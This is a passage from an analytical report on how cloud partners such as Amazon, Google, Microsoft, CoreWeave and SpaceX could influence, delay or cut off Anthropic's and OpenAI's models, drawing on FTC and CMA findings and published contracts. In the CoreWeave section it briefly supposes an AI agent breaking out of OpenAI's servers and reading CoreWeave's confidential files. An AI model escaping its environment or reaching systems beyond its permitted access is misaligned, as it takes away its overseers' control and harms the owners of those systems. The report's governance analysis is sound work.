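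But that calculation assumes any chip can take over any job, which is only partly true because some software is specific to each type of chip. A model's weights are the same on every chip, but the programs that use them differ. Chips vary in how much memory they have, how they divide up large multiplications and how they pass results to each other. Engineers therefore write kernels, small programs tuned to one type of chip, for the most demanding calculations. A compiler supplied by the chip's designer translates the rest of the model's code into instructions for the chip.

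To move a model to a new type of chip, engineers have to write new kernels, divide the weights differently among machines and find out why anything runs slowly. They also have to retest the model, because chips round numbers slightly differently, which can change its answers. Anthropic has already done this work for any Claude model that runs on both Trainium and TPUs, so it mainly needs free machines to move one between them. A model that runs only on Trainium would take longer to move.

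Training a model is harder to move to another cloud provider than serving it to users. A large training run needs thousands of chips on one fast network, often for weeks. Engineers save the model's state at intervals so they can restart after an interruption, but restarting on another company's chips means changing the training software partway through the run. By naming AWS its primary training partner and helping to develop Trainium's software, Anthropic has probably made its training depend more on Amazon than its services for users do.

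Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that moving its workloads to other providers would be "costly" and "time-consuming" and could make its computing less efficient, as quoted by Hindustan Times. If efficiency fell, Anthropic would need more capacity than it had lost, and it has little to spare. It tells investors that customer demand consistently exceeds the computing power available.

Anthropic's contracts also discourage it from moving work between suppliers. If it shifted $5 billion of planned work from Amazon to Google and missed its minimum at Amazon by that amount, it would still owe Amazon the $5 billion and would pay for the work twice. A new supplier gives Anthropic another option, but the minimum that comes with it makes leaving the others more expensive. Anthropic had $69.8 billion of commitments falling due in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than a year's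 revenue at its third-quarter rate. It held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to cover those commitments once but not twice.

Anthropic also has fewer independent sources of chips than it has suppliers. Its hosting contract with Google makes up less than a seventh of its commitments, but if all its Broadcom leases are for TPUs, contracts for hardware that Google designs or hosts make up nearly a third. Access to Nvidia's chips is easier to replace in one respect, because many clouds rent them out and Anthropic can move between those clouds without rewriting much software. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes the most advanced chips for all four designers. Anthropic reports that it has at times been unable to meet demand.

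### The contrast with OpenAI

Amazon and Google seem to have got far less from Anthropic than Microsoft got from OpenAI, which gave it years of exclusivity and a licence to its models and weights. The public record shows that Anthropic's partners have permission to serve Claude to customers, but shows no rights comparable to Microsoft's at OpenAI.

No AGI clause appears in any public account of Anthropic's agreements either. Anthropic had less need for one because it does not seem to have licensed all its future models to anyone or promised any partner exclusivity.

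This evidence is not conclusive. Outsiders did not see the definition of AGI in OpenAI's first contract with Microsoft until seven years after the companies signed it. A securities filing makes a similar surprise less likely at Anthropic, since it would be risky to hide from investors a term that could change contracts worth over $100 billion. But the unpublished contracts could still contain a narrower provision about very capable models.

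Anthropic's backers got a better deal on profits than Microsoft got from OpenAI, whose early agreements capped Microsoft's returns at $92 billion in total. Anthropic sold Amazon notes that convert into ordinary economic stakes with no cap on returns. The notes that Amazon still held before the listing could have become shares worth more than twice Microsoft's cap. However, Anthropic's investors have few announced rights over its models, whereas OpenAI gave Microsoft broad rights over its own.

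Timing probably explains much of the difference. In 2019 OpenAI needed computing on a scale that few companies could supply, and no other cloud company had a stake in it. When Anthropic negotiated with Amazon, it already had Google as a shareholder and could take its business there. OpenAI's early choice of Microsoft still affects its costs. In the accounts that Cape Fear Advisors examined in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue, the direct cost of providing its services, went to Microsoft.

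## Can an investor block or delay a release?

No public document gives a cloud investor a general right to block a lab's model releases. Microsoft probably came closest, because its contract with OpenAI contained consent provisions, but the published evidence doesn't show whether those provisions covered new models. Investors have more ways to delay a release than to prevent one, and they can also put pressure on the people who make release decisions.

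Most of the evidence comes from the FTC and its UK counterpart, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Both obtained contracts and internal documents and removed confidential details before publishing. Their evidence ends by March 2025, before the largest changes to these partnerships.

### Influence without ownership

An investor with voting shares can help choose a lab's directors, but shareholders don't normally vote on individual products. If the investor has a board seat, its director can vote against a release, provided the decision reaches the board. A board observer can attend the meeting and usually speak, but can't vote.

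The investor may also have rights under a contract. A right to be consulted obliges the lab's managers to listen, but they can still release the model on schedule. A right to advance notice gives the investor time to object or to prepare a competing product. A consent right is much stronger, because the lab needs the investor's permission to release the model. A parity clause can delay the launch until the investor's platform is ready to offer the model too. If the two companies review new models for safety together, the investor's power to delay a release depends on whether the lab has promised to wait for the result.

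Amazon and Google have no voting rights at Anthropic, and Microsoft's investment gave it little direct power over OpenAI's releases. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, but under their 2023 agreements it had only the voting rights that typically protect a financial investor and could not appoint a director, according to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025).

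### What the FTC staff found

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Alphabet to hand over information about their partnerships, using a power that lets it study an industry without opening a law-enforcement case. FTC staff asked, among other things, how the partnerships affected "decisions around new product releases", oversight rights and the topics of regular meetings. The companies responded through September 2024.

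In the anonymised findings, "at least one" partnership could mean one, two or all three. Staff also blacked out parts of the text. For example, they disclosed that one partnership gave the cloud company input on something, but not what. They cautioned that the report was not a formal legal or economic analysis and made no judgement about whether anyone had broken the law.

Staff found that at least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the lab, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. The companies had used these rights to different extents, and some rights could affect a lab's daily work more than others. Staff gave no example of a cloud company using these rights to stop or postpone a release. The lack of an example is weak evidence that this never happened, since giving one might have identified the companies.

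Cloud companies could often anticipate a release even without a right to be notified. At least one received weekly revenue figures and customer numbers for the lab's own API, and at least one contract explicitly required the lab to share financial and performance data. At least one partnership let employees work inside the other company's teams, and one company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on information about technology. A lab also has to tell its supplier how many chips it will need. One cloud company described this information as a "crystal ball" for planning its infrastructure.

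Some cloud companies used the partnerships to prepare to compete with the labs. One saw its deal as a "bridge" for learning about frontier models until its own were good enough, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. A cloud company with a strong model of its own loses less if it falls out with the lab, and it may gain if the lab's next release is late.

### How parity can delay a launch

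A parity clause gives an investor the clearest power over release timing in the FTC's evidence. At least one partnership effectively required the lab to maintain parity between the models on its partner's cloud and those on its own API. FTC staff concluded that the lab could not release a new model on its own before launching it on the partner's platform. It also could not attract customers to its own service by offering substantially better models there.

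One cloud company said its "core ask" was to receive models and updates as soon as they appeared elsewhere. It also sought equal features, prices, marketing and pay for salespeople. The published text doesn't show how much of this the company obtained.

If the lab finishes its model on 1 June but the partner needs three weeks to get it running and connect it to its billing system, a strict clause would make the lab wait until 22 June. The partner might be able to stretch those three weeks into three months, depending on terms that staff did not publish. The contract might require the partner to work promptly, or let the lab launch as soon as it has delivered the model. It might also exempt limited previews. A partner that runs the model in its own accounts, as AWS does on Bedrock, has more opportunity to delay a release than one that forwards requests to the lab.

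A parity clause gives the partner no power to withdraw a model, because it only requires the lab to offer the same thing on its own service and the partner's. If the partner removes the model from its platform, the lab has still complied and can go on selling it elsewhere. The clause also cannot force a release, since a lab that keeps a model to itself treats both services equally. It might make a lab more reluctant to act on a safety problem, though, because pulling a model from the partner's platform while keeping it on the lab's own could be a breach.

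In most cases the partner would lose money by delaying a release, because it earns fees on sales of the model. But if the partner were about to launch a competing model, a delay of a few weeks might be worth the lost fees.

Staff did not identify the partnership with the parity clause, and the companies may have changed the clause since. The most similar announced term still in force is OpenAI's April 2026 promise to ship its products first on Azure. That promise could similarly delay a launch if Microsoft wanted to support a new product but needed more time.

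### The UK test

The CMA investigated all three partnerships to decide whether they counted as mergers it could review. UK law recognises three levels of control. The highest is a controlling interest, such as a majority of the votes. The next is de facto control, the practical ability to determine a company's policy. The lowest is material influence, the ability to affect that policy significantly without determining it. "Policy" here means the company's behaviour in the market, including its strategy and commercial goals.

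The CMA looks at votes and board seats, but it also considers whether a company depends so heavily on a supplier, distributor or lender that the other party can influence its decisions. It can investigate even when the shareholding is very small. According to *The Twelve Days of Platy’mas*, a commentary by the law firm Linklaters, the CMA examined Microsoft's partnership with the French lab Mistral, although Microsoft was acquiring less than 1% of the lab, and found no material influence.

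To review a partnership, the CMA must also find either that the target's UK turnover exceeds a threshold (£70 million in the Anthropic cases) or that the companies together supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK. The CMA can therefore find that it lacks jurisdiction even if the investor has influence.

The table compares the three decisions, which the CMA made between September 2024 and March 2025.

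| Partnership | Shares and board | Computing and dependence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon–Anthropic, September 2024 | Notes convertible into non-voting shares | Non-exclusive; Amazon was the primary cloud provider | Turnover and share tests failed; CMA left influence undecided |
| Alphabet–Anthropic, November 2024 | Non-voting shares; no board rights | Non-exclusive; Anthropic had other suppliers, sales channels and investors | No material influence |
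| Microsoft–OpenAI, March 2025 | Largest investor; limited votes; no right to appoint a director | Exclusive until January 2025, then partly relaxed | "High" material influence since 2019, but no de facto control |

### Consultation at Anthropic

The UK decisions name some companies that the FTC left anonymous. According to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), Amazon may consult with and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues and raise its own concerns with them. The CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* describes another right that the published decision omits. Anthropic must notify Amazon first of any potential change of control, so that Amazon has time to make a counteroffer. This right could affect a sale of Anthropic, but not its releases.

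Anthropic also made a long-term commitment to offer future generations of its models on Bedrock, and gave Amazon a non-exclusive license to use its models in Amazon's services. The commitment could lead to a dispute if Anthropic wanted to keep a new model off Bedrock for safety reasons. It gives Amazon a claim to receive models, but not a right to stop Anthropic from releasing them.

The CMA did not decide whether this amounted to material influence, because Anthropic's UK business was too small. Anthropic has since grown so much that its turnover would probably be too high for the CMA to close a similar case on that ground today.

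The decision on Google is more informative because the CMA did assess its influence. Google had consultation rights similar to Amazon's, set out in a side letter that the companies first signed in October 2022. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) accepts that such rights can contribute to influence. But other investors had the same or similar rights, and their interests might not match Google's. The CMA found no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google on commercial policy. They were often in contact, but mainly about technical work on computing and distribution.

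The CMA found that the computing, distribution and funding agreements did not give Google material influence over Anthropic's policy, for instance by requiring Google's consent to a course of action. This is the best public evidence that Google could not veto a Claude release in 2024. The finding doesn't cover the much larger contracts the companies have signed since.

### Microsoft's consent and OpenAI's computing

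Microsoft had far more influence. It acknowledged to the CMA that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had even this much influence, then told the CMA in September 2024 about Microsoft's position in relation to five critical inputs. The CMA redacted the details but calls them "potential levers".

The CMA found that Microsoft could exert significant pressure on OpenAI by controlling its supply of computing power. It also found that something Microsoft did had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and services, but the description of what Microsoft did is missing from the published text. A lab can't offer a popular model without enough servers to run it, so an investor that is slow to provide them can delay a launch without formally objecting.

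The agreements also contained consent provisions. The CMA deleted their subject, along with most of what the internal documents revealed about their use. Three examples survive in part:

- In early 2023, OpenAI discussed with Microsoft a plan to work with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The plan did not go ahead, and the other company seems to have built its product on OpenAI's API without a collaboration.
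- Apple approached OpenAI in the same period about putting ChatGPT features into its devices. Microsoft seems to have been content with that deal.
- In late 2024, OpenAI decided not to pursue something that the CMA does not identify.

The first two examples concern deals with other companies, not new models. OpenAI decided which models to develop, and it released some products that Microsoft had commercial reasons to oppose. In August 2023 it launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which Microsoft told the CMA was aimed directly at Microsoft's own business customers. Microsoft had an interest in citing this example because it was arguing that it did not control OpenAI, but the launch is not in doubt.

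The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but not de facto control. Under the CMA's test, a right to veto a company's proposals counts as influence, while de facto control requires the ability to determine its policy. An investor might therefore be able to block some releases without having de facto control.

The timing also helped Microsoft. Macfarlanes, another law firm, points out that the investigation lasted 15 months, during which the CMA read large volumes of internal documents and the terms of the partnership kept changing. Microsoft relaxed its exclusivity over OpenAI's computing six weeks before the decision, and the CMA gave particular weight to that change. The CMA was also too late to act on the influence Microsoft had acquired in 2019, which is partly why the partnership with the strongest evidence of influence escaped review.

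### November 2023

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman as chief executive. Microsoft had no vote on the board and learned of the decision less than an hour before the public did. The 2019 and 2021 agreements allowed Microsoft to appoint a director, but it never did, and the 2023 agreements did not include that right. Reid Hoffman, who had sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years, had left OpenAI's board in March 2023.

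On 19 November, Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman to run a new research lab. The next day, a large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Microsoft confirmed on the morning of 21 November that it would hire any of them, and that evening OpenAI announced Altman's return. Two directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board.

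The offer was credible because Microsoft had the computers and the licence to continue OpenAI's work. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told an interviewer at the time that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have the people, we have the compute, we have the data". FTC staff cite this remark as evidence of how much technology the partnership gave Microsoft.

The CMA called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver" in these events. Microsoft had little direct contact with the board, and OpenAI's own staff and executives organised the petition. Altman consulted Microsoft about the new directors, but its role in choosing them was not decisive. Musk's lawyer later claimed instead that Nadella vetted and approved them. The CMA's account is more reliable, because the CMA had read both companies' internal documents and was not arguing a case in court. But the CMA also thought that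 Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support.

The crisis was about who ran OpenAI, not a particular model, but it affected the board, which had authority over releases. A month later, OpenAI published a safety plan under which executives would decide whether a model was safe to deploy and the board could reverse their decisions, according to The Star's *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023). The new directors had just seen staff and an investor help undo the board's most important decision within five days. They could still block a release, but they had reason to doubt that their decision would survive if staff and the investor opposed it.

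Microsoft would find it harder to repeat this today because it no longer has exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and OpenAI is winding down transfers of its research methods. Amazon or Google could offer jobs to Anthropic's staff in a similar crisis, but neither has a publicly known licence that would let it continue Anthropic's research.

### The observer seat

In December 2023, Microsoft gained the right to appoint a non-voting observer to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. This made another surprise less likely, since an observer would normally hear about a major decision before the public did. The role gave Microsoft no formal power over the decision, whereas the directors could overrule the executives on safety.

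Microsoft gave up the OpenAI board seat in July 2024, after about seven months. FTC staff cited press reports linking its departure to scrutiny from competition regulators. A company spokesperson said that Microsoft would continue to receive information from OpenAI, and that regular meetings with stakeholders would cover progress and collaboration on safety and security. Microsoft therefore kept much of the access to information that the seat had given it.

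The CMA treated the loss of the seat as a sign that Microsoft's influence had limits. It also noted that the board had grown from four members to ten by January 2025, most of them independent, which could make it harder for any one outsider to sway the board's decisions.

### The joint safety board

Microsoft and OpenAI also had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models before release. Microsoft (2023) described the board, whose processes dated from 2021, in its response to the UK's AI Safety Summit. If a model reached a capability threshold set by the companies, the board would review it before its first release or before a company deployed it in another product. The review included testing what the model could do. Microsoft stated that several frontier models, including GPT-4, had gone through the process.

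The board gave Microsoft a formal role in reviewing the safety of OpenAI's models, which the consultation rights at Anthropic do not clearly provide. The board also gave OpenAI a role in reviewing what Microsoft did with those models. It is unclear whether either company could hold back a model that the other wanted to release.

In the one reported case that tested the board's authority, the investor wanted to go ahead. According to Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, The New Yorker reported that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. McCauley, then an OpenAI director, reportedly heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. The account doesn't explain how OpenAI could have advised against a test that its leadership had not been told about. Perhaps staff involved in the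 safety review knew about it but the directors did not.

Microsoft has changed its account of whether it tested GPT-4 in India. In February 2023, it told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature there in late 2020 using "earlier models". A spokesman later told The New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4. Madhyamam reports that Microsoft confirmed they had after the New Yorker published its investigation. The statement to Semafor may have been about an earlier round of tests, but the denial to The New York Times was wrong if the confirmation is right.

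If the account is accurate, the board could not enforce its rules. Microsoft ran Bing and presumably the copy of GPT-4 behind it, so it could start the test without technical help from OpenAI. The clearance requirement would have worked better if OpenAI had withheld the model, or the key needed to load it, until the review was complete.

It is unclear whether the Deployment Safety Board still exists. The terms Microsoft and OpenAI announced in October 2025 and April 2026 do not mention it. The companies could have kept it under an unpublished agreement, but since Microsoft gave up exclusivity, it has had less reason to take part in OpenAI's release decisions, and OpenAI has had less reason to let it.

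## Can a cloud provider stop a lab's model?

A cloud provider that has no say over a model's release may still be able to take the model down afterwards, because it owns the machines the model runs on. Its contract with the lab determines whether it has the right to do so, and how soon. Microsoft, Amazon and Google's current hosting contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic are not public.

More is known about two suppliers that are not partners in this sense. CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company, has published most of a contract in which it gave up nearly every right to cut off OpenAI's service. SpaceX has told investors that it can end its contract with Anthropic on three months' notice. Terms can therefore differ widely between such contracts, though these two don't prove what Microsoft, Amazon or Google agreed to.

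### Suspension, termination and non-renewal

Suspension is the fastest way to stop a service. The provider blocks the lab's access while the contract continues, so the lab normally keeps its data and its claim to the machines. The contract usually lists the events that allow suspension, such as an unpaid bill or a court order.

Termination for breach lets the provider end the contract if the lab has committed a serious ("material") breach. The provider must first notify the lab in writing and give it time to fix the problem, called the cure period. If the lab denies the breach, the provider can still terminate, but it will itself be in breach if a court later sides with the lab.

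Termination on notice lets a party end the contract without showing fault, by giving the other party an agreed number of days' written notice. A provider that considered a model dangerous would not have to prove it, but the model would keep running during the notice period, and the lab could use that time to move it elsewhere.

Non-renewal is the slowest way for a cloud provider to stop a lab's model. The provider lets the contract expire, which is not a breach unless it has promised the lab an extension.

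Cloud companies' standard acceptable-use terms typically let them suspend customers who break the law or endanger the service, but a lab that spends billions of dollars can negotiate its own terms.

| Route | What the provider needs | When the model stops | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | An event listed in the contract | At once, or after a short warning | CoreWeave, if OpenAI doesn't pay or an authority orders it |
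| Termination for breach | A serious breach that the lab fails to fix | After the cure period and any transition | CoreWeave, which must keep serving OpenAI for a time after terminating |
| Termination on notice | A letter | When the notice period ends | SpaceX, 90 days after giving notice |
| Non-renewal | Nothing | When the contract expires | Anthropic's spending terms with Microsoft (June 2033), Google (July 2033) and Amazon (April 2036) |

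### What CoreWeave promised OpenAI

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI is the best evidence available, because it is the contract itself. The two chief executives signed it in May 2025, and CoreWeave filed it with the US securities regulator after blacking out some numbers and passages. It covers "bare metal", meaning whole physical servers on which OpenAI runs its own software.

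CoreWeave may not suspend the service "at any time for any reason" except in a few cases. It can suspend for outages that both companies have agreed to, such as planned maintenance, and for events beyond its control, such as war or a power failure. It can also suspend if OpenAI leaves an undisputed bill unpaid. Finally, it can suspend if a court or law-enforcement order expressly requires it, or if a regulator with authority over CoreWeave makes a legally binding demand. OpenAI can request a suspension under the attached security standards.

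Even when a suspension is allowed, CoreWeave has to keep it as short as possible. It must tell OpenAI the cause immediately, unless the law forbids it, and use its best efforts to restart service. If law enforcement ordered the suspension and OpenAI wants to challenge the order, CoreWeave has to cooperate.

The list has no exception for a dangerous model. If criminals were using a model on these servers to break into hospital computers, CoreWeave could not suspend OpenAI for that reason without an order from an authority. The contract also expressly rules out termination when OpenAI or its users break the law or the acceptable-use policy. CoreWeave's only remedy in those cases is an indemnity, under which OpenAI covers the cost of claims that others bring against CoreWeave.

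One clause requires both companies to follow six sets of rules, including the acceptable-use policy. The next sentence makes a serious violation of the other five a material breach but leaves out that policy, an omission that seems deliberate.

CoreWeave might not find out about the misuse anyway, because it isn't allowed to look at OpenAI's data unless the law requires it. It is allowed to collect only operating statistics, such as uptime, error rates, security events and server load.

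CoreWeave's options are less clear if an AI agent breaks out of OpenAI's servers and reads confidential files on CoreWeave's own systems. The contract would require CoreWeave to take "all appropriate steps to minimize harm", in consultation with OpenAI. CoreWeave's lawyers could argue that disconnecting the servers was an appropriate step. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the suspension clause lists all the grounds for suspension, and break-ins aren't among them. The contract also gives OpenAI a right to probe CoreWeave's security, so a break-in by one of its agents might not be a breach of contract.

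CoreWeave can terminate the contract if OpenAI becomes insolvent, or if OpenAI commits a material breach and doesn't fix it within the cure period. CoreWeave redacted the length of that period. OpenAI gets extra time if it is working hard to fix the breach, unless the breach is an unpaid bill.

After terminating, CoreWeave must normally continue the service for a transition period, which OpenAI pays for. The minimum length of this period is also blacked out, but CoreWeave must give at least two weeks' written notice of the last day. If it terminated over unpaid bills, it has to continue the service only if a blacked-out condition is met. Once the transition is over, CoreWeave may sell the servers or reassign them to another customer, but it must first remove OpenAI's technology.

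CoreWeave's fastest way to stop OpenAI without a government's help is therefore to wait for OpenAI to miss a payment. CoreWeave should know in advance, because OpenAI has to warn it if OpenAI expects to be unable to pay at any time in the next four months. No visible clause lets CoreWeave end the contract just by giving notice.

The order forms for particular blocks of servers take priority over this text, so they could change any of these terms. CoreWeave has filed a contract with Meta that shares some definitions with OpenAI's almost word for word, so parts of the OpenAI contract are probably CoreWeave's standard form. But it would be odd for a cloud company to promise every customer not to terminate for unlawful use.

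### SpaceX and the 90-day exit

SpaceX rents Anthropic computing capacity at Colossus and Colossus II, its data centres in Memphis, Tennessee. The contracts have not been published, so the evidence about them comes from each company's prospectus and from online posts by Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX.

In May 2026, SpaceX told investors that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 and that either party could end the agreements on 90 days' notice (quoted in Willison 2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) adds up the payments over the full three years, so its total is accurate only if neither company leaves early.

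Musk soon described a much shorter deal, writing that SpaceX had not committed to leasing Colossus for years. He said the agreement was a 180-day lease that either side could cancel on 90 days' notice "thereafter". Taken literally, that would guarantee Anthropic nine months. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* instead describes an initial three months followed by the 90 days' notice, for a total of six months. Outsiders can't tell which is right without the contract.

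The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* quotes posts in which Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short term because it might need the capacity back if computing became very scarce. He promised not to leave Anthropic "hanging" and to provide a "reasonable off-ramp". Anthropic should not rely on that promise, because a court would look first at the contract, and neither prospectus description mentions any off-ramp beyond the 90 days.

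*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Collins, 2026) reports that in June SpaceX also cited the exit right as its reason for not filing the agreements with the securities regulator. US rules require companies to publish contracts on which their business substantially depends, and SpaceX presumably argued that it could not depend on a deal that might end in three months.

By October, Anthropic and SpaceX had enlarged the deal and added new lock-in periods. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026), an account of Anthropic's prospectus, reports that these periods end in January and March 2027. Either company can then cancel on 90 days' written notice, so the contracts could end as early as about late April and late June 2027.

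The $120.5 billion total is therefore a maximum, as IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) also points out. If either party gave notice at the first opportunity, Anthropic would pay SpaceX at most about $22 billion from December 2026 onward (seven months at $3.1 billion a month).

Anthropic would still lose a lot of capacity. In the second quarter of 2026 it spent about $1.9 billion a month on computing from all its suppliers, and SpaceX alone will charge $3.1 billion a month once everything is in place. Prices differ between suppliers, and Anthropic is buying more from the others too, but SpaceX could be one of its largest suppliers in early 2027. SpaceX also has the easiest known exit of any of them. Anthropic has been buying capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware, so it would struggle to replace SpaceX's machines in three months.

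SpaceX doesn't need a reason to give notice. It could leave because it wanted the chips for its own model, Grok, because another customer offered more, or because Musk had decided that Claude was dangerous. But the notice right would be little use in an emergency, since Claude would keep running for another 90 days.

The most recent sign of a split is weak. On 11 November an X account shared what it said was a summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts. According to the summary, the SpaceX contract would not extend beyond mid-2027. Neither company confirmed this, and Infobae found no report of a cancellation notice. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite. In earlier posts, quoted in Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*, he had written that the deal might end or be renewed at a lower, equal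 or higher price.

### What little is known about the three big clouds

Anthropic's contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft seem much harder to leave. Infobae, citing the trade publication Data Center Dynamics, describes them as mostly non-cancellable except after a serious, uncorrected breach.

That description comes from a prospectus, which describes what Anthropic owes. It covers when Anthropic may leave, but not when a supplier may stop serving it. Amazon could have a broad right to suspend Anthropic's account, or it could have given up that right by contract, as CoreWeave did. The press accounts are consistent with either.

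Nonpayment is the most likely ground for a cloud company to stop a lab's model, since few suppliers agree to provide service without payment. At the time of its listing, Anthropic had enough cash to cover a year of commitments. But it warns investors that its infrastructure costs are largely fixed while most of its revenue depends on customer usage, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. If growth fell short for long enough, a supplier might gain a right to stop Claude for reasons unrelated to safety.

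A cloud company could also reduce a lab's capacity without invoking any of these rights. Anthropic tells investors that its suppliers might favour their own AI products in pricing, platform placement or access to computing. It might be hard to prove that a supplier did this on purpose. If Google delivered chips three months late and blamed a shortage, Anthropic would have to show that the chips had gone to Gemini instead and that the contract forbade it.

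OpenAI has warned prospective investors that its business could suffer if Microsoft "modifies or terminates its commercial partnership with us". The warning was in a financial document seen by CNBC, Nair and Dey reported for Reuters in March 2026. In the same document, OpenAI described Microsoft as the source of "a substantial portion of our financing and compute".

OpenAI replied that this was a standard legal risk factor and that Microsoft would remain a critical long-term partner. "Similar language has been in place for years," a spokesperson added, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a ‘Risk Factor’ Ahead of Potential IPO*. Microsoft declined to comment.

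The reply is plausible, since companies list every serious risk they can think of, partly because investors can sue over one they left out. The warning is good evidence that OpenAI depended heavily on Microsoft, but it doesn't establish that Microsoft could terminate at will, because a partnership can also end through a breach, an expiry date or a mutual agreement. Microsoft modified the partnership a month later, with OpenAI's consent, and the change made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft.

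### When a government applies the pressure

A government may want to stop a lab even when the lab's cloud provider does not. In 2026, during a dispute that lasted months, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. It did so after Anthropic refused to let its tools be used in certain offensive operations, according to a Politico report cited in Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*. Such a designation restricts what the military buys and can affect contractors that use the supplier's products in military work. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the US military, so each had a reason to distance itself from Anthropic.

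None of the cloud providers seems to have stopped a lab's model in its commercial business. Google opened a new Claude service in October, and Microsoft's enlarged contract with Anthropic took effect in November. Both companies also bought shares at the listing. However, the designation may have removed Claude from some military work.

The case is less informative about how a cloud company would respond to an order addressed to it. Under its contract with OpenAI, CoreWeave could suspend service for as long as needed to obey a binding demand from its regulator. A designation of OpenAI would not obviously be such a demand, because it would restrict purchases by someone other than CoreWeave. If CoreWeave dropped OpenAI merely to please a government customer, it would probably breach the contract. It might try to rely on the clause about events beyond its control, which covers "government actions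 or restrictions", but that clause applies only if CoreWeave could not reasonably have worked around them.

The US government also used export controls in the same dispute. The Commerce Department restricted exports of two of Anthropic's models, then lifted the restrictions in late June. Export rules apply to every company that supplies the model abroad, so they can restrict access through all cloud providers at once, whereas a single provider can cut off access only through its own service.

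### Would one provider's stop be enough?

Suppose a lab rents 50 units of usable capacity from cloud A, 30 from cloud B and 20 from cloud C. It needs 80 units for its work, including users' requests, training and research, so 20 are spare.

If A stops, 50 units remain, enough for 62.5% of the work. If B stops, 70 remain, enough for 87.5%. If C stops, the remaining 80 units cover all of the work, and users might not notice. The lab can do all of its work without any one supplier that provides no more than the lab's spare capacity.

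These figures apply when work can move at once. To see what happens when it can't, suppose the lab had spread its work in proportion to each cloud's size, with 40 units on A, 24 on B and 16 on C. The table shows how much of the total work continues if none, half or all of the interrupted work can move to free machines elsewhere.

| Cloud that stops | Nothing can move | Half can move | Everything can move |
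|---|---|---|---|
| A (50 units) | 50% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| B (30 units) | 70% | 85% | 87.5% |
| C (20 units) | 80% | 90% | 100% |

When A stops, better software for moving work hardly helps, because B and C have room for only 10 of A's 40 units of work. When C stops, the other clouds have exactly enough room for its work, so the result depends entirely on how much the lab can move.

Neither lab is likely to have that much spare capacity. Anthropic tells investors that its customers want more computing than it has. If demand in the example were 120 units instead of 80, all 100 units would be in use, and losing even the smallest cloud would immediately cut the work by a fifth.

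In their report, FTC staff concluded that contracts and technical barriers could make it harder for a lab to leave its cloud partner or to use several clouds at once. The contracts may include exclusivity or spending commitments.

The contractual costs should matter less if the provider is the one that ends the service. If Amazon wrongfully cut Anthropic off, Anthropic could probably cancel the contract and would no longer owe the minimum, so it would not pay both Amazon and a replacement provider for the same work. Exclusivity would be an equally weak obstacle, since a provider could hardly cut a lab off and still insist that it use no other provider.

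Changing providers after a sudden stop would be technically harder than an ordinary move. A lab that chooses to change providers can test its model on the new chips while the old ones are still running. After a sudden stop, it would have to do that work while its service was down. It might also have to retrieve its data from the company that had locked it out, unless it kept copies elsewhere.

Anthropic is better prepared than most labs to lose computing capacity, because its software already spreads work over several kinds of chip. But the software can only use machines that are free, and Anthropic warns investors that its other infrastructure might not be able to make up for the loss of a large facility, according to Newsbeast.

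When Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, a stop in service would have left OpenAI without computing capacity. OpenAI now rents from several suppliers, including CoreWeave and Amazon, but how it divides its work among them is not public.

A lab can also stop its research and use those machines to serve its users. Anthropic's users need at most about a third of its computing, which would be about 27 of the 80 units in the example. Even in the table's worst case, 40 units of work continue. Anthropic treats its computing as "a single, shared resource", according to Tom's Hardware, so it could probably make the switch fairly quickly, though some research machines may be poorly suited to serving users.

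Customers who buy Claude through a cloud company are more exposed to a cutoff. Amazon could stop selling Claude on Bedrock while still renting machines to Anthropic, and spare capacity at Google would not help Bedrock's customers until they signed up with another seller. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue came through the three clouds in the first half of 2026, so one of them could badly hurt Anthropic by ending its Claude sales, even if the model kept running.

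A single supplier probably could not take Claude offline for everyone, but it could make Claude slower, scarcer or unavailable to some customers. Stopping the model completely would take several suppliers acting together, or a government that could give orders to all of them.

### What the provider would lose

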